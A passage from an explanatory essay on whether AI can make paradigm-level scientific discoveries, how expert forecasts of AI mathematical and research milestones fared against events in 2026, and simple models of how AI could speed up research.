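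*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* also raises several objections to its own argument. Some phenomena may have no simple theory. Physicists can calculate a planet's orbit without knowing what the planet is made of, because the details hardly affect its motion. When a protein folds, small details can matter a great deal, so an accurate prediction may be the best anyone can get. AI systems may also develop theories in a kind of mathematics they can't explain to people, in which case insisting on human understanding would slow them down.

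The most important objection is that physics itself may be the obstacle. Quantum gravity, the missing theory that would combine general relativity with quantum mechanics, is the usual example of what AI might discover next. *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (Farmer, 2026) argues against the expectation that AI will succeed in physics as it has in mathematics, where it has proved famous theorems. The effects of quantum gravity should become strong at energies about a million billion times higher than those in the largest particle collider. An AI could propose a hundred consistent theories, and physicists might have no experiment to tell which is right. On the checkability hypothesis, AI should therefore reach quantum gravity very late, however imaginative it is.

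The paper's main proposal relies on consistency being easier to check than truth. An AI would propose temporary axioms, use algebra software to work out what follows from them, and change the axioms whenever they led to a contradiction or disagreed with data. This is generate and test applied to the foundations of a theory. Physicists have already automated parts of this process. One program starts from a description of how particles behave at low energies and searches for deeper theories that would produce that behaviour, though only among theories of a type that people have defined.

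### No new paradigm so far

In August 2026 Jedlička concluded that AI had made no discovery comparable to the most transformative ones in the history of science. According to Jedlička, AI's greatest successes were solutions to specific, existing problems within established frameworks.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the other mathematical results of the following autumn were more impressive than anything Jedlička could have considered, but they fit the same description. In physics, no AI has yet proposed a theory that physicists treat as a serious rival to general relativity or the standard model.

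The boundary may be less sharp than this suggests. Mullainathan, whose team found that the orbit model had missed Newton's law, calls the May disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture a real conceptual advance. 张 reports Mullainathan's view that the AI did more than search by brute force because it introduced some new, small-scale abstractions. The AI still combined ideas that were already in the mathematical literature. If large theories grow out of many small abstractions, AI may be closer to the top tier than its finished results imply, but these abstractions are little evidence of that if large theories need a different kind of idea.

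### Theories that nobody has accepted yet

A theory can exist for years before a field adopts it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth moves through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light waves, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists, including Michelson, kept the ether and assumed that something was hiding its effects. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shrink just enough to cancel the expected signal. Special relativity made the ether unnecessary in 1905, but Lorentz believed in it until he died in 1928. Einstein's Nobel Prize was for the photoelectric effect, not for relativity.

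Natural selection took even longer to win over most biologists, and Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance, published in 1866, attracted little attention until 1900. Jedlička expects that theories from AI could be accepted just as slowly. A theory that conflicts with a field's accepted concepts may look like one of the confident errors, or hallucinations, for which language models are known, and a physicist who dismissed such a theory without reading it would usually be right.

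The lack of a recognised theory is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that AI has produced none. Suppose a field takes ten years on average to recognise a new paradigm, with the same chance in every year. If AI had produced three such theories a year ago, there would be a 74% chance that nobody had recognised any of them yet. After ten years, the chance would be only 5%. A lack of recognised theories in 2026 is thus weak evidence about what AI produced in 2025, but if there were still none in 2035, the evidence would be much stronger. The possibility that a theory has been overlooked is not a reason to think that one exists.

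The delay between proposal and acceptance would be shorter for a theory with a clear test. Astronomers confirmed general relativity's prediction about starlight within four years, despite a world war. If an AI proposed a theory that explained an anomaly in existing data, physicists could check it in weeks, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Anyone who predicts when AI will reach the top tier should therefore say whether they mean when the AI proposes the theory or when the field accepts it.

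## What experts forecast, and how the forecasts fared

Since at least 2016, AI researchers have forecast when AI would reach certain scientific milestones, and it has now reached some of them. Before 2026, most expected AI to take over routine research first and to solve famous open problems decades later. Routine research did come first, but probably by only a few months.

### What the surveys asked

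The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project that questions people who publish at leading AI conferences. In October 2023 it received answers from 2,778 of them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the results. The survey asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that a top laboratory could get AI to do the task within a year if it chose to. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each person gave dates for only four tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates.

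Five of the tasks are clearly research:

| Task | Tier | Even chance, as forecast in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve an open language model on a benchmark | Routine | By 2028 | Feasible by 2026 at the latest, since agents now run training experiments alone |
| Replicate a machine-learning study | Routine | By about 2035 | Around the end of 2025, if the agent may use the original code |
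| Carry out a study and write a paper fit for a leading machine-learning conference | Routine, or technique if the paper introduces a method | After 2033 | Unclear, because human referees have not compared such papers blind |
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem | Could be any | After 2033 | By July 2026 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and think up the theorems too | Technique or higher | After 2033 | Not yet |

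All five tasks require the AI to work without human help, so they test autonomy as well as difficulty. None requires a paradigm-level theory. The closest in the survey is a sixth task, in which an AI explores a virtual world and writes down the equations that govern it. Respondents gave AI an even chance of doing this by about 2035. But somebody has to build those equations into the world first, so an AI could succeed without inventing a new concept.

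### Decades that turned into months

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 with 1,580 participants (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Their median date for the mathematical problem was about 2054, roughly 30 years away (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Only 19 months later, in July 2026, a public model proved the cycle double cover conjecture from a single prompt, and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which was on the mathematician Stephen Smale's well-known list of problems for the next century. The forecast error is slightly larger under the survey's definition, because a task can count as feasible up to a year before anyone does it.

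Respondents predicted the order of the milestones much better than the dates. They expected AI to replicate papers well before it solved the mathematical problem, and that is probably what happened. The evidence for replication is weak, though, because CORE-Bench, which agents have nearly solved, gives them the original code. PaperBench requires agents to write the code themselves, and the best agent scored far lower on it at its launch. If replication means writing the code from scratch, AI may have settled a famous conjecture before it could reliably replicate an ordinary paper.

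The date of 2054 could be a quirk of how the survey worded its questions, since wording affected the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening, and the other half for the chance that it would happen by a given year. For AI that beats humans at every task, the first group gave an even chance within 17 years, while the second group's answers implied 34 years. Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks, which sounds like nearly the same event, moved the combined date from 2047 to 2116.

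After a survey, analysts also have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Both steps take judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about AI, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field.

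Even allowing for all this, the forecast was much too late. For the question about all tasks, the more optimistic wording shortened the combined forecast from 24 years to 17. The same proportional reduction would cut 30 years to about 21 and move the forecast from 2054 to about 2046, still two decades late. If optimists were more likely to take part, the whole profession's median would have been later still.

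AI researchers have sometimes expected progress too early, judged by their own later forecasts. Eighteen of the tasks in the 2023 survey had also appeared in 2016, and for 15 of them the later respondents gave later dates. Anyone who looked only at that record might have expected AI to progress more slowly than forecast.

### A panel that gave its reasons

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month it asks computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers new questions, and has them explain their answers. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments that were mostly about geopolitics.

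LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. The 277 experts who replied in August and September 2025 gave median answers of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar numbers. The experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter put the chance at 50% or more and another quarter at 10% or less.

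People with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. They also pointed to AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and to the clear structure and verifiable results of mathematics.

Forecasters who gave low estimates cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the Millennium problems. They thought AI's Olympiad results proved little, since Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, and noted that AI was solving under 10% of the hardest FrontierMath problems. One doubted that training could make a model better than human experts at all, because training requires problems for which good answers can be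 rewarded. Many argued that solving a Millennium problem would take "deep conceptual breakthroughs", and some thought that these would need an entirely new kind of AI.

So the panel's disagreement was much the same as the one between the depth and checkability hypotheses. A year later OpenAI had announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Hassabis was nearly right about the timing. He had forecast 12 to 18 months and it took 20, though a rival company produced the solution.

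One specialist on the panel showed the low forecasters' mistake most clearly, writing that AI could apply known techniques and get new results, but only ones that "would be very easy for top working mathematicians". The specialist may still be right about the known techniques, since nobody has yet shown that either proof needed a new kind of mathematics. The mistake was to assume that any result within reach of known techniques must be easy. That was reasonable when only humans applied the techniques, because no human could try as many of them on as many problems as AI can.

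Low forecasters also appealed to base rates. Only one of the seven problems had fallen in the 25 years since the prize began. If solutions arrive at random at that steady rate, then

**chance of at least one solution in t years = 1 − e^(−t/25)**

Counting from September 2025, this gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The median expert's first two answers, 10% and 20%, nearly match these figures, which assume that problems will continue to be solved at the old human rate and that AI will share the credit each time. The experts probably didn't calculate it this way, but the match suggests they expected AI to make little difference before 2030.

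### Scoring a 10% forecast

The institute will be able to score LEAP's forecasts as the questions resolve. One common measure is the Brier score. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and

**Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²**

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 10% for an event that happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, which is very poor. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

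In LEAP's wave 13, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of 2026. If the Riemann proof counts, their Brier score on that question is 0.81.

That doesn't show that they were badly calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, so some of them have to happen. Suppose she gives 10% to each of ten events and exactly one occurs. She scores 0.81 once and 0.01 nine times, for an average of 0.09, far better than the 0.25 she would get by always answering 50%. If you looked only at the one event that happened, she would seem much worse than someone who always answers 50%.

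One event is still some evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose a good forecaster's "10%" events happen 10% of the time, and a poor one's happen half the time. If one of these events happens, that outcome is five times as likely with the poor forecaster. If you began by thinking it four times as likely that she was the good one, the odds would now be five to four that she was the poor one. You would trust her less but still be unsure. The number of people who gave the same answer makes no difference, because 277 experts who all miss the same event have still been tested on only one event.

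### What counts as solved

A forecaster's score depends on the resolution criteria, the rules fixed in advance that decide whether an event has happened. Writing these rules down makes it harder for people to change their standard afterwards. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have accepted AI solving a Millennium problem as a sign that it was time to panic. Now that it has happened, he complains, people reply that of course AI can do that, and name some new feat that would really change their minds. But a written rule can also resolve a question in a way that has little to do with AI.

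In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains his forecasts on the Millennium question. He took the question to mean that a problem is solved when the Clay Institute says it is. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. For a solution to count by the end of 2027, someone would have had to publish it by the end of 2025. Mayland therefore gave 2027 only a 2% chance. He was much more optimistic than the median expert about the later dates, giving 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Hassabis's statement influenced him most.

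Even if a suitable journal had published OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution on the day of the announcement, the rule's two-year wait would run until September 2028. So the 2027 question will very probably resolve as "no", even though AI solved the problem over a year earlier. The table shows the scores if the Clay Institute recognises a solution in 2029 and credits AI.

| Deadline | Resolves as | Median expert's forecast | Score | Mayland's forecast | Score |
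|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 2% | 0.0004 |
| End of 2030 | Yes | 20% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.36 |
| End of 2040 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.04 |

Mayland would score best on every line. But the only Millennium Prize awarded so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, came more than seven years after the solution appeared. A similar delay this time would push recognition to 2033 and change the 2030 answer to "no". The median expert would then beat Mayland on that question by 0.04 to 0.16, solely because of the delay.

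The phrase "substantially assist" is also open to interpretation. LEAP defined it to mean that a hypothetical jury of five specialists would agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI. Forecasters with high estimates tended to count any real acceleration of the work, while those with low estimates tended to read the definition strictly. The Riemann proof should qualify under either reading, since Tao had thought that even people and AI together might need until about 2050 to make progress. If AI did only the tedious parts of a proof, five specialists could easily disagree about what people would have managed alone.

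Questions with stricter wording get later forecasts. Metaculus (2024), a website that pools forecasts from its users, has a question on when an AI "operating independently" will settle a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 the median answer was December 2035, though only 17 people had taken part, so it is weak evidence. The Riemann proof wouldn't qualify, because Alpöge steered the work. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof might, if a journal accepts it and the dispute over credit is settled in the AI's favor. Someone could therefore believe both that AI solved a Millennium problem in 2026 and that this question will stay open for years.

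### A bet conceded early

In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a bet with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Besiroglu would win if, by 2030, AI could autonomously produce number theory papers that Litt judged to be as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt $750.

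At these odds, Besiroglu would break even on average if he had a 25% chance of winning, because a quarter of $750 equals three-quarters of $250. On money alone, accepting the bet made sense for Litt only if he thought Besiroglu's chance was lower than that.

Litt conceded in early August 2026, days after OpenAI announced ten new mathematical results from its Astra model. He hadn't technically lost, and he said that AI still hadn't produced such papers but would very soon. His concession is therefore a forecast, though an unusually costly one.

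Litt's account of what he got wrong is more useful than the result. He had assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, he says, the models do excellent work in "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. He had also thought that they lacked certain abilities which good research requires. He says they acquired some of these faster than he expected and still lack others, but the missing abilities matter less than he thought because the models are so far beyond humans in other ways.

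People usually predict when AI will reach a tier by listing the abilities a human needs for the work and asking when AI will have them all. If AI can substitute one ability for another, this method gives a date that is too late.

### Who came closest

The experts' forecasts were wrong about programming as well as mathematics. LEAP's wave 4, which closed on December 20, 2025, covered AI research and included a question about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the institute wrote up the results. However, the hardest set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had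 solved three between them, so the experts' apparent five-year error comes down to two problems.

Todd compared a wider range of forecasts with what happened over 18 months:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, best score | 32% (Todd's own, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, from METR | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
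| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and usually not by much. What they expected within six months took between six and 18. Todd gave a Millennium solution by the end of 2027 a 7% chance, and calls that "woefully off". One reason for the error was the depth hypothesis, the expectation of a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

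Another reason was mathematical. A score that grows exponentially takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who adds two points over each such period, instead of doubling the score, will quickly fall behind.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives company leaders a much worse record. By September 2026 it had settled five prominent public predictions, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included three predictions for 2025: Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human.

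The two tallies disagree less than they seem to. The *Ledger* marks each prediction as right or wrong, so one that comes true six months late counts as a miss, whereas Todd treats it as nearly right. The *Ledger* also picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. Todd counts several benchmarks and time horizons that all rise when models improve, so three misses in the same direction are much weaker evidence than three independent misses would be.

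Forecasters were wrong about what AI would be able to do, but they correctly expected the rest of the world to respond slowly. Most predicted that AI would have little visible effect on economic growth and employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had much.

### Current forecasts for the higher tiers

Several well-known forecasters have moved their dates since the autumn's mathematical results. Their headline dates are hard to compare because the forecasters are predicting different things.

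| Who, and when in 2026 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 10 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, barring a large deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 10 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, October | AGI, with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
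| Shane Legg, November 25 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 13 | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 13 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, November 27 | A rapid rise in ability that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, November 27 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

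Legg and Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, both use the term AGI, but Legg's definition is much easier to meet. By minimal AGI he means a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Most people have never invented a reusable technique, let alone a theory, so AI could reach minimal AGI and still do nothing above the lowest tier. Hassabis's 1911 test requires an AI to come up with general relativity, which puts his version of AGI in the top tier. If no AI has proposed a great theory by Legg's date, that would not be evidence against his forecast.

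An AI that could replace the best AI researchers belongs mainly in the middle tier. It would have to invent training methods and choose good experiments, in a field where researchers can often settle an argument within days by running a benchmark. Matching the best experts in every field would require much more, because some of them work on theories that nobody can test yet. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are consistent with this difference. An AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks could also do AI research, so it can't be the more likely of the two.

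In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario that many people thought absurdly fast. Todd reports that events have since moved 70 to 90% as quickly as it described, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of its time. At that pace, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would happen 27 to 34 months after publication. The group has now sharply shortened its forecasts. Before the November update, even the author who expected automated AI researchers soonest gave only a 50% chance of their arriving before 2029. The main new evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up one laboratory's work.

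These forecasts are not all independent. Patel cites fast progress in mathematics as a major reason for changing his mind, and the other forecasters have seen the same results. If mathematics is a special case because proofs are so easy to check, several of them may have made the same mistake of generalizing from it. Erdil, however, has seen the same evidence and still expects full automation to take until about 2040.

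### What the misses mean for other sciences

Experts may have been wrong about mathematics because they underestimated how fast AI was improving in general, in which case their forecasts for biology, chemistry and physics are probably too slow as well. Or they may have understood AI's abilities fairly well but underestimated how much easy checking would help it in mathematics. In that case the error should extend to other easily checked work, such as programming, and much less to the laboratory sciences. The forecasting errors on programming and task length fit both explanations, since programs can check most of that work too.

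Even if forecasters misjudged AI's general ability, they shouldn't correct for it by dividing every date by the same number. A forecaster might expect a new drug to take four years to find and ten years to get through trials and approval. If she concludes from AI's results in mathematics that it will do the thinking ten times faster than she assumed, she should cut the four years to about five months. The ten years stay the same unless somebody finds a quicker way to run trials. Her total drops from 14 years to a little over ten. Dividing the whole forecast by ten would give less than a year and a half, far less than trials and approval alone would take.

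Such a correction would matter more for LEAP's 2040 drug forecast than for its 2030 one. In 2025 the median expert expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 5% of US sales of recently approved drugs in 2030, and 25% in 2040. Forecasters who gave low numbers pointed out that approval usually takes over ten years and that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have started the last phase of trials. Nothing in 2026 weakened that argument, so the 2030 forecast needs little revision. But a drug that AI discovers in 2027 could be on sale by 2040, so the experts may well have been too cautious about that year. The superforecasters, whose forecasts for mathematics were far too slow, expected 45% for 2040.

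Some forecasts about science are hard or impossible to score. LEAP's experts expected the share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that engage with AI to rise from 3% in 2022 to about 30% in 2030. But the method relies on abstracts, and several panellists observed that researchers may stop mentioning AI there, just as they no longer mention using a computer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports on a survey by OpenAI in which 250 people imagined an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. Nearly all of them thought AI would bring it sooner, but nobody can check their answers because nobody will observe how long the discovery would have taken without AI.

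LEAP's broadest question shows how hard it is to word a forecast for the upper tiers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in 2025 the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks, independently develops new cures for cancer, outperforms every human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The software could arrive years before the cures, and it isn't obvious how to score a forecast when only part of the scenario comes true. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement on the EA Forum, also argued that the institute had misreported what the panel's answers to this question meant.

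Samuel Rodriques's twelve problems for biology would make better forecasting questions than a Millennium problem, because a laboratory can settle them without a prize committee's two-year wait. Forecasters who blame their mistakes in mathematics on a general underestimate of AI should now expect several of the twelve to be solved soon. Those who think they went wrong only because checking mathematics takes so little effort should give much later dates. If both groups recorded their probabilities now, twelve results would provide much better evidence of who was right than one could.

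## How each tier changes the speed of research

How much faster research goes once AI reaches a tier depends on how much of the work belongs to that tier and how long everything else takes, so knowing when AI will reach the tier isn't enough to predict the speedup.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which researchers spend 60 on routine experiments, 30 on developing techniques and 10 on theory. (These shares are only an assumption, and the real ones differ widely between fields.) If AI does the routine work ten times as fast, the 60 weeks shrink to six, but the other 40 remain. The project now takes 46 weeks, so research is about 2.2 times as fast, not ten times. The general rule, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, is

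**overall speed-up = 1 / (s₁/k₁ + s₂/k₂ + …)**

Here each s is a task's share of the original work, and each k is the factor by which AI speeds up that task.

| Work that AI does ten times as fast | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Routine experiments | 6 + 30 + 10 = 46 weeks | 2.2 |
| Routine experiments and techniques | 6 + 3 + 10 = 19 weeks | 5.3 |
| All three | 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 weeks | 10 |
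| Theory alone | 60 + 30 + 1 = 91 weeks | 1.1 |

Speeding up theory saves nine weeks whether AI masters it first or last. If theory comes first, the total falls from 100 weeks to 91, which hardly matters, but if it comes last, the total falls from 19 weeks to 10, and research goes nearly twice as fast. Mastering the top tier therefore speeds up research much more once AI can do the rest.

Even if AI did the routine work instantly, 40 weeks would remain and research would be only 2.5 times as fast. That would still be enough for some ambitious targets, such as doubling scientific productivity within ten years, the aim of the US government's Genesis Mission and the main case in *The Industrialization of Research*. With the shares assumed here, AI could double productivity by making routine work six times as fast, without speeding up anything else.

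### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that AI does the same tasks, only faster. But a new technique can remove tasks. Before PCR, biologists who wanted many copies of a piece of DNA usually had to insert it into bacteria and grow them for days. If a technique made half of the routine experiments in the example unnecessary, it would save 30 weeks even if nobody ran the remaining ones faster.

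A theory can save work by redirecting it. Special relativity gave physicists much less reason to build ever more sensitive instruments for detecting the ether. Running the old experiments ten times as fast would have been much less useful. Because the formula bases the value of theory on the ten weeks people spend on it, that value can be far too low.

Waiting has the opposite effect. Suppose the project also includes 50 weeks of waiting for cells to grow, for a turn on a shared instrument or for patients to respond to a drug, so that it takes 150 weeks in total. If AI does all the other work ten times as fast, the project takes 60 weeks, and the speed-up falls from 10 to 2.5. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would take 50 weeks, a speed-up of 3.

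A laboratory can make up for some of this by running several projects at once. Each discovery still takes as long as before, but the laboratory makes more of them per year. Once it runs out of benches, instruments or staff, new ideas have to wait.

### Seven hours a week and a growing queue

Many scientists already report such a queue. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. They also analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and 2,690 specialised scientific models. The economist Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, discusses the results in an interview with Gamble, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026).

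The researchers reported that AI saves them about seven hours a week. If they work 40 hours, they can do their old work in 33, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. But 88% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking what the AI produces, and nearly half spend more than a quarter. Someone who spends a quarter of those seven hours checking has a speed-up of about 1.15 times.

Meanwhile, 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as the bottleneck, and the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Codreanu expects discovery to speed up most in fields that can test their hypotheses on a computer.

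If AI suggests more hypotheses than a laboratory can test, the laboratory has to get better at choosing among them to make more discoveries. Suppose a laboratory thinks of 20 hypotheses a year, tests them all and finds that two are right. With AI it thinks of 40, of which four are right, but it can still test only 20. If it picks 20 at random, it still makes two discoveries a year on average, and after three years it has 60 untested hypotheses. If AI could pick 20 that included all four right ones, the laboratory would make twice as many discoveries with the same equipment.

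Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help by scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value. Deciding how much each should count is harder, since an easy experiment may teach little and a valuable one may well fail. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders.

The survey has obvious limits. The seven hours are the researchers' own estimate, and Google sells some of the tools covered. The survey also didn't assess the quality of the hypotheses, so a growing backlog could mean that laboratories lack capacity or that AI suggests many hypotheses not worth testing. Codreanu suspects that most of the hypotheses are worth investigating.

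About half of the researchers also said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, although most thought it had made their field more ambitious. If AI makes the obvious next experiment so easy that people rarely attempt anything else, the lowest tier could speed up while the other two slow down.

### More papers on fewer topics

A much larger study, *Artificial Intelligence Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), found a similar tension in the scientific literature. It examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model used the titles and abstracts to classify about 311,000 of them (0.75%) as research that used AI.

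Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. But papers that used AI covered a narrower range of subjects. On a map that places papers on similar subjects close together, samples of these papers spread over a region 4.63% narrower than samples of other papers. Scientists who built on a paper that used AI also engaged with one another 22% less than those who built on other work.

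The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers. It doesn't mean that science as a whole has lost 4.63% of its topics since AI arrived. AI papers are less than 1% of the total, so they could hardly have had such an effect.

The figures also don't show that AI tripled anybody's output, because energetic, well-funded scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. Hao and colleagues compared scientists in similar positions early in their careers, and the advantage remained. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because two scientists with the same early record can still differ in funding or ambition.

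Chance could also produce part of the gap if a single AI paper is enough for someone to count as a user. Suppose 0.75% of all papers used AI at random. A scientist with ten papers would have a 7% chance of having at least one AI paper, and a scientist with 30 would have a 20% chance. AI users would then be more productive on average even if AI didn't help them.

Teams on AI papers had 1.33 fewer members on average, and most of the difference was in junior scientists, meaning those who had not yet led a project. This is consistent with AI replacing some of the routine work that juniors do, although computational projects may need fewer people anyway.

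The team found that the availability of data best explained the narrower range of topics. AI research clusters where data is plentiful, whereas a topic's popularity or funding had almost no connection with AI use. Most of the papers used older methods that learn from large datasets, so the pattern may not hold for current agents. If it does, AI will produce many more results in well-studied areas, and the number of papers will rise faster than the number of new techniques and theories.

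### What human judgement does to the pace

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, offer an economic model that gives the choice of questions a place of its own. They divide research into four stages: asking a question, having an idea, designing something to test (a molecule, for instance) and testing it. A team's productivity is the product of its productivity at each stage:

**ω = α × β × γ × δ**

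New knowledge then grows in proportion to ω, the number of scientists and the stock of existing knowledge.

A tenfold improvement at any stage multiplies this product by ten, whereas in the bottleneck formula a tenfold improvement in routine work made research only 2.2 times as fast. They differ because the bottleneck formula adds up time, while the product is more like a series of yields. If a team asks questions that are twice as fruitful, every later hour of work is worth twice as much. A bad stage reduces the whole product in the same way. If AI made a team ten times better at each of the first three stages, but the team could test only a thousandth of what those stages now produced, its overall output would be no higher than before.

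Real research has both features, so neither formula alone is enough. Someone who chooses better questions gets more from each experiment but still has to wait for the result.

Agrawal and colleagues think AI helps most with designs, as AlphaFold did by predicting the shapes of proteins, and less with finding questions. They expect human judgement to remain necessary, especially where data is scarce. They use "judgement" to mean the ability to recognise what matters about the world as it is or might be, which includes weighing conflicting goals, guessing at causes and drawing analogies. These abilities are much of what a new theory requires.

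However, they assume that judgement will stay hard for AI over roughly the next ten years. They don't derive this assumption from the model, and they allow that AI might eventually acquire human-level judgement. We therefore can't use their paper to settle whether AI will reach the top tier, but it is useful for working out what happens if AI doesn't.

They also report estimates by the economist Charles Jones. Cognitive labour makes up roughly a third of the economy, and Jones finds that even infinite automation of all of it would raise output by only 50%. The bottleneck formula gives the same answer, since 1 / (1 − 1/3) is 1.5. In a more detailed model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, automation raises output just 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% after 40. These figures describe the whole economy, where people also have to drive lorries and build houses, so research could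 speed up much more.

### When the research improves the researcher

AI research speeds up further AI research by producing AI systems that are better at doing it. In most other sciences, a discovery does little to speed up the next one.

Whether this leads to runaway progress depends on how fast the work gets harder. Suppose a laboratory takes 12 months to develop a new model, and each new model doubles the speed of research. The easiest improvements come first, so each model needs more work than the last. If each needs 1.5 times as much, progress accelerates, and the next two models take nine months and just under seven. If each needs three times as much, progress slows, and the next two take 18 months and 27. Waiting also limits the pace, because if training a model takes three months, no generation can take less than that, however clever the researchers are.

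*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, models this process by treating coding and research taste separately. It uses the name Automated Coder for the milestone at which AI can do all of a company's coding. Coding and computing power together determine how many experiments a laboratory can run. Research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments, determines how much it learns from each one. The model assumes that the very best human researchers have enough taste to make about four times as much progress as typical ones with the same experiments.

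Coding an experiment is mostly routine work, while much of research taste belongs with inventing techniques. A laboratory that automates only the coding runs short of computing power sooner, because it has more experiments to run. Better taste lets it progress faster on the computers it already has. This is why the project's next milestone, an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers, requires both coding and taste.

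### How much faster is Anthropic?

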